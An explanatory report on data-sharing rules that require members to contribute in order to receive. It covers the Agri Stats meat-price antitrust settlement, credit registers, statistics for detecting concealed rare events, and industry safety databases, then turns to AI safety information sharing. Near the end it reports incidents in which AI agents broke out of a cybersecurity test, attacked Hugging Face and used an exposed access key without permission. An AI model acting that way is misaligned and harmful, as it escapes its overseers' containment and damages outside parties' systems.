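A price cut would be profitable for the processor only if rivals took more than eight weeks to match it. A weekly report could reveal the cut in about two weeks, so the processor keeps its price at $10 and its customers pay more, even though nobody has colluded. Figures on output and costs can have a similar effect because they help a firm predict what its rivals will charge.

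Shared data also help firms that do collude. Cartel members are tempted to undercut one another in secret, and the others can use good data to identify and punish those who do. Firms may also be more willing to start a cartel if they know they can police it.

The government also argued that the reports gave processors a bargaining advantage over buyers, who couldn't get them. Suppose a supermarket buys a million pounds of chicken breast a year at $2.00 a pound. The processor's Agri Stats report shows a national average of $2.20 and ranks its price fifth-highest of six, with only one rival charging less. The processor can then ask for $2.20, worth another $200,000 a year, with little fear of losing the customer. Another supermarket pays $2.40 for the same product and would bargain harder if it knew the average, but Agri Stats won't sell it the report.

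Restaurants, farmers and workers could not buy the reports either. An Agri Stats employee told a restaurant group that sharing them would be unwise because the group might quote profit figures back to Tyson, one of the largest processors, in a negotiation. The Department of Agriculture published some market data, but it was less detailed, and chicken and turkey processors supplied their data voluntarily.

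### Two uses of the give-to-get rule

The give-to-get rule required processors to submit complete data, so they could not leave out the plants whose data would reveal the most. The government alleged that this served the members' common aim of raising profits for all processors.

The rule also kept out buyers, who had no plants to report on. Agri Stats could have charged them a fee instead of requiring data. When asked about the policy, its president said that the company's customers were the producers and that it did not interfere in their relationship with buyers.

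Conditional membership also created evidence of an agreement, which the government needed because Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not cover firms that act alone. To persuade Tyson to report on all its pork plants, Agri Stats promised to bring in two of Tyson's competitors, JBS and Hormel, and both joined within the year. When Seaboard, another competitor, temporarily left the pork reports, a Smithfield vice president asked Agri Stats when it would return.

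A firm can have an innocent reason for asking such questions, because a data pool is more useful to each member when others belong. But the questions also suggest that each competitor supplied its data on the understanding that the others would do the same. A consortium that openly exchanges data on those terms would have trouble denying this, so it has to base its defence on what data it exchanges and how members use it.

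#### Why good checks counted against Agri Stats

Audits help a give-to-get rule work, but the Justice Department listed reliability among the features that make an exchange more dangerous, along with commercial sensitivity, fine detail and recent data. Its example of reliability was a trusted third party that audits the data and discloses their sources.

A processor that suspects its rivals of reporting false prices can't safely rely on those prices when it sets its own. The government argued that by validating the data, Agri Stats reduced distrust between competitors and cheating on agreements, two common obstacles to coordination. Agri Stats had claimed in a presentation that its information was more trustworthy than what a processor might hear directly from a competitor.

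Checking less would make false data more likely, but an operator can choose to collect data that poses less risk to competition. A reliable record of a borrower's missed payments helps a lender judge the borrower but is little help in predicting what other lenders will charge. PayNet also audited its data but left out interest rates.

### The evidence on prices

In a competitive market, unusually high prices should fall about as often as unusually low prices rise, other things being equal. The government's expert, the economist Marc Rysman, tested this with chicken prices. He tracked the prices of the ten products at the top and the ten at the bottom of the sales reports' ranking by "economic impact" for one and two months after each report. Processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price the report showed as low as to cut one it showed as high.

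Higher feed costs or general inflation could also make price increases more common than cuts, so the result depends on how well the analysis accounted for them. It is consistent, though, with testimony from executives at some of the largest processors, who could not recall using Agri Stats data to lower a price and win market share.

Rysman also studied what happened when reporting stopped. Agri Stats suspended its pork and turkey reports in late 2019 in response to private antitrust suits. After allowing for other influences, he found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 per cent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 per cent. For bacon, he could study both the start and the end of reporting. Prices rose by more than 20 per cent after the reports began and fell by about 8.6 per cent after they ended.

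The pork and turkey figures are the top of a range. They are also hard to separate from the effects of the lawsuits, because processors accused of price-fixing had reason to price more cautiously with or without the reports. The pandemic then disrupted meat production within months. The bacon result is harder to attribute to other causes, because a single outside event is unlikely to raise prices when reporting starts and lower them when it stops.

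#### Agri Stats's reply

Agri Stats denied the allegations, arguing that the government had no evidence of market-wide harm and that benchmarking makes the industry more efficient. Its president said the reports had helped chicken producers expand production and reduce costs, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026).

The government agreed that shared data can help less efficient firms catch up, but added that a firm has less reason to invest in a better method if its rivals can quickly copy it. Lower costs help buyers only if processors pass on the savings. Rysman measured prices, so his estimates should already include any savings that reached buyers. If they are right, the harm to competition outweighed those savings.

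His estimates were never tested at trial. The parties proposed their settlement days before the trial was due to start, according to Common Dreams' *'Stinks of Rotting Meat'*.

In a related case, turkey buyers sued processors and a data company. After examining the evidence, a judge in Illinois let some claims against Tyson and one other company go to trial but ruled for other defendants without a trial, according to Law360's *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit*. These claims concerned price-fixing, so the ruling does not decide whether the exchange alone raised prices.

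### What the settlement changed

The government and Agri Stats filed their proposed settlement in May 2026. The table compares its main terms with the company's earlier practice.

| | Earlier practice | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Weekly sales reports on individual products | No sales reports or advice based on prices |
| Production, costs and labour | Figures for individual companies and plants | Mostly industry averages or averages for each quarter of the ranking |
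| Age of the data | 6–13 days in weekly reports, 30–60 days in monthly ones | At least 45 days on average, and at least 90 days from any production decision they reflect |
| Identities and rankings | Usually disclosed | Hidden |
| Who can buy | Processors that contribute data | All interested domestic purchasers, for most reports |

The 45-day limit rules out weekly reports but affects the monthly ones less, because their data were already about 45 days old on average. The switch to averages probably matters more, because a processor can no longer follow a particular rival's plants. The settlement also sets minimum numbers of contributors for the remaining figures, much as CoStar does for hotels.

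Agri Stats cannot require buyers outside the processing industry to contribute data, and cannot charge them more than the average price that small processors pay. Supermarkets and restaurants are therefore no longer excluded from the reports. The ban on requiring data does not cover processors, so Agri Stats may still be able to require them to contribute in exchange for the reports.

The government chooses a monitor to check compliance for up to seven years, and Agri Stats must pay the monitor. The settlement lasts ten years, though the government can ask the court to end it after seven. Agri Stats admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay the states $350,000, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant*.

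#### Critics and the court's approval

Critics thought the terms were far too weak. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, complained that Agri Stats had raised meat prices for decades and was merely being told to use discretion in future. Basel Musharbash, an antitrust lawyer, told Common Dreams that the deal legalised price-fixing as long as giant retailers and distributors could join in.

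Musharbash's objection shows a limit to selling the reports more widely. A supermarket with the same figures as its supplier can bargain better, but it may not pass the savings on to shoppers. Wider sale also does not stop processors from monitoring one another. The settlement relies on averages, older data and the end of the sales reports to prevent that.

Critics and the government disagree about whether Agri Stats must stop issuing sales reports entirely. The American Economic Liberties Project claimed in *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* that the company could continue to issue them, while the Justice Department says it required Agri Stats to stop completely. The summary in Mondaq may explain the difference, since it describes a ban on the reports in their current form that still allows some combined sales data. The subsidiary Express Markets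 may also keep selling its own price reports.

A federal court in Minnesota gave the settlement final approval in September 2026, according to Clough's *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement* (2026). A judge reviewing such a settlement decides only whether its terms fall within the range of the public interest, and gives the government considerable deference, so the approval doesn't mean that the court accepted Rysman's findings.

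Private plaintiffs have won much more money. Poultry workers, who accused processors of using shared pay data to hold down wages, reached settlements totalling $398 million. Agri Stats agreed to remove plant-level labour costs from its chicken reports, according to a press release from the workers' lawyers (GlobeNewswire, 2026, *Groundbreaking Wage Suppression Case Against Poultry Industry Ends with Landmark Settlements*). In November 2026, a judge approved about $90 million in settlements that turkey buyers had reached with six producers and Agri Stats (Wood, 2026, *Turkey Buyers Get Final OK For $90M In Price-Fixing Deals*).

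### When competitors may share data

No American statute expressly bans competitors from exchanging information. But courts may treat an exchange as evidence of secret price-fixing, or find that the exchange itself breaks the law, as Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing* explains. If the firms have not agreed on prices, courts generally weigh the exchange's harm to competition against its benefits, an approach called the rule of reason.

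Using an intermediary does not make an information exchange lawful. In July 2026, Pepsi and other food companies sued sugar producers for allegedly exchanging non-public prices through a market analyst, according to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026). Britain's competition authority is investigating suspected information sharing among large hotel chains through a data provider, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026).

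#### The Spanish credit register

The European Court of Justice viewed credit bureaus favourably in its 2006 *Asnef-Equifax* ruling. Asnef-Equifax ran a register in Spain that showed lenders how borrowers had repaid. Ausbanc, an association of bank customers, challenged the register, and Spain's Supreme Court asked the European Court how the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements applied to it.

The court held that such a register does not, in principle, restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, the register does not let users identify the lenders behind the records, and all lenders have access on terms that don't discriminate in law or in practice.

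The court reasoned that exchanging information is dangerous when it reduces uncertainty about competitors, while a register reduces uncertainty about borrowers. A register can also make it easier for borrowers to switch lenders and for new lenders to enter the market. Even a register that restricts competition may qualify for an exemption if its benefits are large enough. Some applicants will pay more or get no loan because of their records, but the court required only that consumers gain overall.

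Agri Stats would have had trouble meeting these conditions, because it listed participants and served industries in which a few large firms produce much of the meat. The access condition would have been less of a problem, since it protects competing lenders but not their customers. The American case also challenged the exclusion of buyers.

A give-to-get rule can meet the access condition if every lender faces the same terms. But the condition requires access "in practice", and identical terms may still shut out a new lender with no records to contribute. A grace period like Britain's three months makes the rule easier to defend.

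#### Australia's approval

Australia's competition authority applied a different test to the country's credit-data code. It can authorise an arrangement that might otherwise break competition law if the public benefits outweigh the harm. The European Court's three conditions help decide whether a register restricts competition, whereas an arrangement that may restrict competition can still pass the Australian test.

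The authority had reason to look closely, because lenders that agree to withhold data from anyone who breaks their rules are jointly deciding whom to exclude. It approved the enforcement provisions only until the end of 2026, so it can reconsider them if the market becomes more concentrated or lenders find new uses for the data.

#### The safest data to share

These approvals don't protect everything that lenders exchange. In early 2026, South Korea's competition authority fined four large banks a total of about $192 million for exchanging data on loan-to-value ratios, the share of a property's price that a bank will lend, according to Mondaq. Staff met to hand over printouts with thousands of figures whenever another bank asked, and the authority found no record of a refusal. Unlike credit files, which describe how borrowers behaved, the printouts showed how much each bank was willing to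 lend. Credit files can also reveal some of a lender's terms, though, as PayNet's did with contract lengths.

Sharing technical data about outside threats carries less antitrust risk. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* contrasts the threat signatures and defensive measures that the statement covered with prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans. A list of malicious files helps a security company protect its customers without showing what its rivals charge.

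Commercial data are safer to share when they are older and less detailed, but no age is safe in every industry. The Justice Department notes that figures several months old may still be current if firms renew contracts only once or twice a year. It also warns that sharing averages or anonymous data can reduce competition. An average price that covers only a few close competitors may reveal more than one firm's costs from three years ago.

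### Guidance for new exchanges

American firms that want to design a lawful exchange now have less official guidance. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. The agencies had promised in those guidelines not to challenge most collaborations whose members held no more than 20 per cent of the market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*.

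The 20 per cent limit did little to help pools like Agri Stats's, which need most of an industry to join. Guidance on the kind of data and the terms of access would help them more than a higher market-share limit.

The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and took public comments until late May. They were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They appear not to have issued new guidelines by late November, when a Skadden survey of recent antitrust developments mentioned none. That month, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quoted antitrust experts on safety cooperation between AI developers. Most of these experts opposed a legal exemption but wanted clearer guidance.

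An operator can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The operator has to describe the exchange before starting it, which leaves time to change who gets access or remove sensitive data if the department objects.

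## Applying the rule to rare events

A credit bureau soon notices when a lender stops sending its monthly records. But a chemical company that reports no explosions for five years may be hiding them or may not have had any.

### How long an honest member can have nothing to report

Suppose serious events happen to a firm at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance that an honest member has none to report in *T* years is

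e^(−rT)

where *e* is about 2.718. A firm that averages one event every five years has a rate of 0.2. Over five years *rT* is 1, so an honest firm has a 37 per cent chance of a blank record. At one event every two years, *rT* is 2.5 and the chance falls to 8 per cent.

An operator that expelled every member with a blank record would lose many honest ones. Suppose a pool has 100 members, each averaging 0.2 events a year, and ten of them hide every event. After five years, about 33 of the 90 honest members will have had no events. The operator will see about 43 blank records, and about three-quarters of them will belong to honest members.

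#### A member that hides half

A careful cheat would report some events and hide others. Suppose a member averages two events a year and reports only one of them. Suppose also that the operator knows the true rate and wants a test that catches this member 80 per cent of the time and wrongly accuses an honest member no more than 5 per cent of the time.

The number of random events in a period varies more when the average is higher, which makes it awkward to compare two members with different averages. Taking square roots avoids this problem, because the square root of the count has a standard deviation of about ½ whatever the average, as long as the average isn't very small. After *T* years, the square root of the honest member's count will be around √(2*T*) and the cheat's will be around √*T*.

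To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, the operator must set its cut-off 1.645 standard deviations below the honest member's average. To catch the cheat 80 per cent of the time, the cut-off must also be 0.842 standard deviations above the cheat's average. The two averages must therefore be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard deviations apart, or about 1.243, since each standard deviation is ½:

√(2*T*) − √*T* = 1.243

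0.414 × √*T* = 1.243

√*T* = 3.0, so *T* is about 9 years

By then an honest member would have reported 18 events on average and the cheat 9, and the operator would accuse anyone who had reported 11 or fewer. The approximation is close to the exact calculation, which gives 5.5 per cent false alarms and 80 per cent detection.

The test needs about 18 expected events whatever the rate, so the wait grows quickly as events become rarer.

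| Average events a year | Chance that an honest member reports none in five years | Years needed to catch a member that hides half |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Practically zero | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.005% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 36 |
| 0.2 | 37% | 90 |

By contrast, if a lender should supply 100,000 records a month and that number varied at random, its standard deviation would be about 316. Withholding half the records would leave a gap of 50,000, far too large to be chance. With the same test, the operator could detect the withholding of about 800 records, less than 1 per cent of the total, after one month.

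Both calculations assume that the operator knows how many records to expect, which is optimistic for rare events. A firm that has two accidents a year and hides one submits as many reports as a safer firm that has one accident and reports it. If the operator doesn't know which firm is safer, it can't tell them apart by counting reports, however many years of reports it collects.

### Other ways that rarity strains the rule

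As with cyber threats, counts can mislead, because one report may be more useful than thousands of others. The losses reported to ORX in its first five years totalled €21.8 billion, according to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*, or about €343,000 each. A single €1 billion loss would equal about 2,900 average ones but add only one to a member's count. A bank could look generous by reporting 1,000 card frauds while hiding the rogue-trading loss that other members most need to study.

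Nil returns are hard to verify. One unreported accident proves a nil return false, but an auditor who finds none may have looked in the wrong place. The member may also be honestly mistaken, since a firm that inspects its pipes once a decade can truthfully say it knows of no cracks even if there are some.

Exclusion can also hurt people outside the pool. A lender shut out of a credit bureau bears much of the cost itself, but if an excluded chemical company misses a warning about a faulty valve, its workers and neighbours may be hurt too.

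Suppose a warning in the pool would prevent a fire that would cost a company £5 million and its neighbours £20 million. When the company decides whether to contribute, it may consider only its own £5 million. If it doesn't contribute, it can't see the warning, and the fire does £25 million of damage, five times the loss it considered. A pool operator that cares about the neighbours will also be reluctant to exclude anyone, and members who realise this have less reason to fear exclusion.

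The rule may also shut out a new plant that has had no accidents to report, much as it can shut out a new lender with no records.

### Large losses in bank pools

Banks have to contribute to ORX's loss exchange to use it, and its €20,000 threshold is low enough that a typical bank has plenty to send even in a year without a disaster. The 2011 standards contain no separate procedure for a bank with no new losses, which would still have to send its past losses and its gross income for the quarter.

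Under the standards that Laycock prepared, a bank reporting a loss of €10 million or more must also give one to three alleged causes, the legal jurisdiction, the type of counterparty or claimant, and its own role in the event. Unlike the bank's role, the cause may be a matter of opinion rather than fact. ORX's September 2025 edition still has categories for large losses.

A low threshold ensures that every bank contributes something, but it doesn't reveal a missing large loss. Suppose a bank reports 350 losses a year and suffers a €10 million loss every two years on average. The annual count would vary by about 19 by chance, so the operator would not notice if one loss were missing. The operator could count large losses separately, but the rate would then be only 0.5 a year and the long waits in the table would apply.

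The standards also let banks report some of their largest losses late. A bank that sets money aside for a lawsuit may wait until the case settles to report the amount, unless it has already disclosed it publicly, because its opponents might otherwise get the figure and use it. Allowing this delay probably makes banks more willing to join, but until a case settles, the operator can't easily tell a permitted delay from concealment.

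A bank could also fail to report an event by putting it in another category. If a customer obtains a loan by fraud and never repays it, the bank may record the loss only as a bad loan. ORX's 2011 standards therefore required banks to review every credit loss above €500,000 for an operational cause. If a bank found such a cause but couldn't separate the operational share of the loss, it had to report the full loan amount.

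Each member was expected to have an independent person review its data every year, though the reviewer could be a colleague from the credit department. ORX also tested the data and ran an annual attestation. The accounting firm PwC passed questions about particular losses on to the bank concerned and returned the answers.

Very large bank losses often become public through the courts or the press. ORX runs a separate news service that collects publicly reported losses, and comparing its data with members' submissions could expose a loss that a member left out. This check would not catch a loss that the bank settled privately.

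### The Process Safety Incident Database

In 1995 a group of companies asked the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, to build a shared database of accidents. Vaughan and Kelly describe the database in *CCPS Process Safety Incident Database (PSID)*. Exxon provided the software for free. Exxon's own database already held nearly 10,000 incidents, but most companies had far fewer, and a single site that recorded only major accidents might need many years to find a pattern.

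Under the original database's explicit give-to-get rule, only companies that submitted data could get information from it. Each company had to submit between one and ten incidents a year, depending on its sales. An incident could be a fire, an explosion, a death, several injuries or a significant release of hazardous material, as long as it offered an important lesson. Significant near misses also counted, so a company could meet its quota even if nobody was hurt.

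A quota stops companies from staying silent, but it doesn't make them report every incident. A company that has 12 incidents and a quota of three can send the three least embarrassing. It could also leave out incidents that might lead to litigation or were "otherwise sensitive", which probably describes many of the worst. But if companies had been required to report everything, their lawyers might not have let them join.

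CCPS protected contributors by destroying every record of a company's identity once an incident had passed its checks. Companies could also leave out the incident's city, state and date, including the year. This makes it hard to trace an accident to its source, but it also prevents auditors from later comparing the pool with a company's own files. The administrator relied on experience to judge whether an account made sense, and sent questions back to the company before accepting it.

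AIChE's *Participant's Agreement for Participating in CCPS Process Safety Incident Database* requires members to provide a minimum number of incidents, "actual or 'near misses'". It has no provision for reporting zero incidents, so a company with no accidents must find a near miss or ask for a waiver from a committee on which every member can have a seat. CCPS can expel a company that fails to meet its obligations, and can close the database if submissions fall too low to sustain it.

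The rule now appears softer. According to AIChE's *Participation in PSID*, last updated in May 2024, all participants "should" submit at least one incident a year, whatever their size. Under AIChE's *Project Scope*, the steering committee is responsible for creating incentives for companies to submit incidents, which suggests that the existing rule doesn't bring in enough of them.

The database is small. Powder & Bulk Solids' *7 Chemical Process Safety Resources You Need to Bookmark Now* puts it at more than 830 incidents over more than two decades, while AIChE's own page gives over 710. Vaughan and Kelly listed 24 participating companies. If membership had stayed at that level for 20 years, 830 incidents would average about 1.7 per company per year, near the bottom of the original range. Membership has surely changed, so this is only a rough estimate.

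Members may use the information only inside their own companies and need CCPS's written approval to discuss it with anyone else. An engineer who learns from the pool that a certain type of reactor can explode therefore needs approval before warning a nearby non-member that has one.

### Aviation's exchanges

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs several exchanges that avoid much of this problem by collecting data on more common events or ordinary flights. Participants submit data and get access to dashboards in return (IATA, 2026).

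#### Incident reports

The Incident Data Exchange (IDX) collects reports of hazards and incidents, from bird strikes to problems with dangerous cargo. It had 343 participating organisations by the end of June 2026 and processed more than 740,000 reports in 2025. That is an average of about six a day per participant, so most airlines would soon stand out if they reported nothing. IDX takes about ten hours to collect as many reports as the chemical database's 830.

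IATA makes the exchange's tools and reports free to airlines that contribute. DataIQ's award profile, *Grand Prix*, describes dashboards for regulators and other stakeholders, so contributors may not be the only users.

Even a large collection of reports can be incomplete. Airlines were supposed to send every air safety report to an earlier exchange each quarter, but IATA's *STEADES Safety Trend Evaluation, Analysis and Data Exchange System* called the data a low estimate of the actual number of incidents. IATA considered the written accounts more valuable than the totals.

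IATA's database of aircraft damaged on the ground has the clearest rule on participants that submit nothing. Under terms dated January 2018, IATA would exclude a participant that failed to submit data on time for two consecutive periods. Submissions were due twice a year, so a participant could go about a year without submitting before being excluded. Near misses counted as reportable events, but the terms didn't specify what a participant with neither damage nor near misses should send.

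IATA calculated damage rates per 10,000 flights. It took airlines' flight counts from industry databases, so an airline couldn't lower its damage rate by inflating its count, but ground-handling companies supplied their own counts. Airlines and handlers might both report the same damage, so IATA matched their reports by flight number, date and aircraft registration to avoid counting it twice. Matching could also reveal damage that only one of them had reported.

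#### Flight data

IATA's Flight Data Exchange (FDX) goes further because members can contribute without having had an incident. Airlines upload the raw data their aircraft record, and IATA searches it for signs of danger, such as unstable approaches and ground-proximity warnings. An airline with no such events still contributes data from its ordinary flights. IATA can then verify, without relying on the airline's word, that nothing went wrong on the flights it examines.

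The exchange had 239 participants by mid-2026 and processed over 9.5 million flights in 2025, about 40,000 per participant. According to IATA's *Flight Data eXchange (FDX)*, the system processes only a sample of flights. An airline could still leave out a flight that went badly, but IATA could find the missing flight by comparing the uploads with the airline's schedule.

Airlines that join FDX also get access to IATA's accident database, according to the exchange's website. An airline may go decades without an accident, so it makes sense to exchange everyday data for information about these very rare events. IATA collects the accident data itself and also makes it available to the industry in an annual safety report, so airlines outside the exchange can still learn a good deal about accidents.

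Free access doesn't persuade everyone to join. IATA describes participation in the Asia-Pacific region as uneven, and attributes this partly to limits on sending data across borders, worries about confidentiality and the risk of legal action. Offering a better reward wouldn't enable an airline to share flight data that it can't lawfully export.

### What can stand in for events

These operators use several contribution requirements for members that may have no serious events to report. The table compares these requirements with signed nil returns and with alerts that go to everyone.

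| Substitute | What it proves | How a member can fake or evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed nil return | A named person has stated that the firm knows of no event | Avoid looking, or define the event narrowly |
| Near-miss reports | Staff notice and record lesser problems | Send trivial cases and hold back the serious ones |
| Evidence of how hard the firm looked | The firm had a real chance of finding an event | Run easy tests, or leave out the ones that failed |
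| Fee | The firm values access | Pay in order to stay silent |
| Urgent alert to all | Somebody has reported a danger, though the recipients have proved nothing | Send it late, or make it too vague to use |

#### Nil returns

A signed nil return makes it riskier for a member to hide an event, though it doesn't help the operator find a hidden one. A member that stayed silent can later claim it misunderstood the rules, but that excuse is weaker if a senior manager signed a false statement.

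Suppose a firm gains 5 by hiding an accident but loses 30 in access and reputation if it is caught lying. If the accident has a 20 per cent chance of coming out through a court case or a former employee, the expected loss is 6, so the firm does better to report it. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the expected loss falls to 3 and the firm does better to lie. Nil returns are therefore most useful for events that are hard to keep secret, such as explosions, and least useful for faults that a few engineers found and quietly fixed.

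The wording also matters, because a manager can honestly sign a statement that the firm "is aware of" no serious incidents if nobody has told the manager about any. A better form would define a serious incident, name the records the firm searched, and require the signature of someone with access to those records.

#### Near misses

Counting becomes useful again with near misses because they are more common than accidents. Suppose a member has one serious accident every five years and 20 near misses for each accident, or four near misses a year. An operator could take about four and a half years to catch a member that hides half its near misses, compared with 90 years for one that hides half its accidents. An honest member has only a 2 per cent chance of having no near misses in a year.

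Near misses may also contain many of the same lessons as catastrophes. Sepeda argues in *Lessons Learned from Process Incident Databases* that catastrophes almost always have early signs and seldom happen the first time a system fails. But a firm that reports 50 near misses may still be hiding an explosion. High counts can also come from a careful firm whose staff report everything, so an operator that treated high counts as a sign of danger would soon get fewer reports.

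Near misses are easy to inflate because they don't have to cause any damage. A firm with a quota of three could report a worker who nearly tripped, a gauge that briefly stuck and a valve that someone almost left open. The manager of the chemical database checks submissions for relevance, which should remove the most trivial ones, but deciding what an event would have led to takes judgement.

#### Evidence of looking

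A nil return means more if the member can show how thoroughly it searched. Suppose a dangerous fault appears in one of every 1,000 tests. A firm that runs 100 tests has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, while a firm that runs 3,000 has only a 5 per cent chance. Both can truthfully report finding nothing, but only the second firm's report is reassuring.

The operator therefore needs to know the number and kind of tests as well as the results. ORX's income figures and IATA's flight counts measure how much opportunity there was for something to go wrong, not how thoroughly anyone looked for problems. A bank with a large income and poor controls may have many losses that it never discovers.

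A firm can fake effort by running thousands of tests on equipment it already knows is sound. It can also leave a failed test out of its report. The operator can limit this by choosing the tests itself or analysing the raw results, as IATA does with flight data. This costs more and requires members to reveal much more about their operations.

#### Fees

A new or very safe firm that has nothing to report can gain access by paying a fee. IATA sells subscriptions to safety indicators drawn from industry data, and also offers exchanges that are free to contributors. IATA's *Strengthening aviation data through industry participation* describes a scheme in which airlines pay less for data subscriptions as they contribute to more programmes.

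If the fee is too low, though, firms will pay to avoid contributing. The firm in the earlier model loses 7 by contributing, so it would rather pay any fee below 7. A higher fee would keep that firm contributing, but might shut out the small newcomers the fee option was meant to help. The operator could offer newcomers a discount, but it would then have to decide which firms really have nothing to report.

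The chemical companies had to submit incidents as well as pay a fee, which covered the cost of the database. The initial fee was $6,000 for CCPS's sponsors and $12,000 for other companies. Vaughan and Kelly thought this reasonable because investigating one major accident could cost over $20,000.

#### Alerts to everyone

A database operator can address the harm from excluding non-contributors by sending urgent warnings to every firm that might need them and keeping the detailed records for contributors. Sepeda suggests using incident databases as a source for safety bulletins such as CCPS's *Process Safety Beacon*, with summaries written for engineers or front-line workers.

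Giving away warnings makes membership less attractive, but it need not remove the incentive to contribute. The firm for which full access is worth 10 and contributing costs 7 gains 3 by contributing. If free alerts provide 2 of the 10, the firm gets only 2 by staying out and still does better to contribute, but if they provide 4, it does better to stay out. The operator therefore has reason to limit free alerts to the hazard and the immediate remedy, and to reserve the full investigation, the searchable history and the comparisons between members for those who contribute.

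An alert may also make a firm more reluctant to report. If only three companies use a certain reactor, an urgent warning about it could reveal to the other two who had the accident. The operator can leave out details to protect the firm, but without the type of reactor, nobody will know which equipment to check.

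## Whether the rule suits AI safety findings

A safety finding is an incident, a dangerous capability, a failed safeguard or an alarming test result that an AI developer observes in its own systems. The developer's rivals may soon face the same problem. But because they compete with it for customers and investors, the developer has the same reasons as a lender to stay silent. Reporting the finding may also lead to regulatory action and lawsuits.

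### What developers exchange now

The main channel for sharing AI safety findings is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the voluntary agreement its members signed in March 2025 to share three kinds of information. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards. The second is threats, such as attempts to break into a model or tamper with it. The third is "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

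Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. Like SCOR's limits on marketing, these limits should make members less afraid that rivals will profit from what they disclose. But the limits are hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns what a rival's model can do will remember it when planning the next product.

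The same brief uses the phrase "reciprocal character" of information sharing, but only to mean that everyone contributes and benefits. The FMF's public descriptions mention no minimum contribution, no nil return and no loss of access for a member that shares nothing, so on the published terms a member can read everything without contributing. The full agreement is unpublished and could contain such requirements. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, notes that outsiders cannot tell how the agreement will be enforced, "if at all".

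Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have shared some information. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the forum's February 2026 update, mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, but gives no figures for how much each member supplied. In June 2026, the FMF's director told Congress that every member had joined what he called a "side agreement" (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

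OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also used the FMF against companies that copy their models by training new ones on the models' answers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. An unnamed source said US officials estimate that this copying costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit. Each company gains from a warning about a copier, and giving one reveals little about its own failings, so this kind of sharing may not need a penalty for companies that stay silent. That reasoning doesn't apply to a report that a company's own agents broke into someone else's computers, because the report would expose the company's failings.

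OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct exchange in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results that August. This came close to strict reciprocity, since each company gave the other access to its models. Neither had to trust its rival's account, because each did the testing itself. But the exercise covered models already on sale, not incidents inside either company.

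#### Centres and standards bodies

In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Many American industries have an ISAC, where firms exchange warnings about security threats. The plan gave the job of creating it to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the National Cyber Director's office, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 an official described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, by the information-technology industry's IT-ISAC, argued for using existing centres. A separate body that also calls itself the AI-ISAC announced its launch in October 2025 in a press release carried by KTLA,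 *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

The government moved faster on software flaws that AI systems find. In July 2026 it announced a coordination group of AI developers and providers of essential services, such as banks and hospitals, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group includes developers of open-source models, but it covers weaknesses in the providers' software rather than the developers' own safety failures.

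Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's earlier reporting, says SAFA's planned work includes rules for reporting incidents and a scheme for accrediting auditors. The founders have not decided who can join or on what terms, so it is not yet clear whether members would have to contribute findings.

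### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Other developers soon found similar incidents of their own.

The table gives the dates for five cases. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, and the Anthropic dates come from a July 2026 Anadolu Agency report.

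| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public | Through whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hijack a disused German wiki | Spring 2026 | Before the press report; exact date unclear | Early September 2026 | Reuters |
| OpenAI model uses an exposed access key without permission | By 25 May 2026 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
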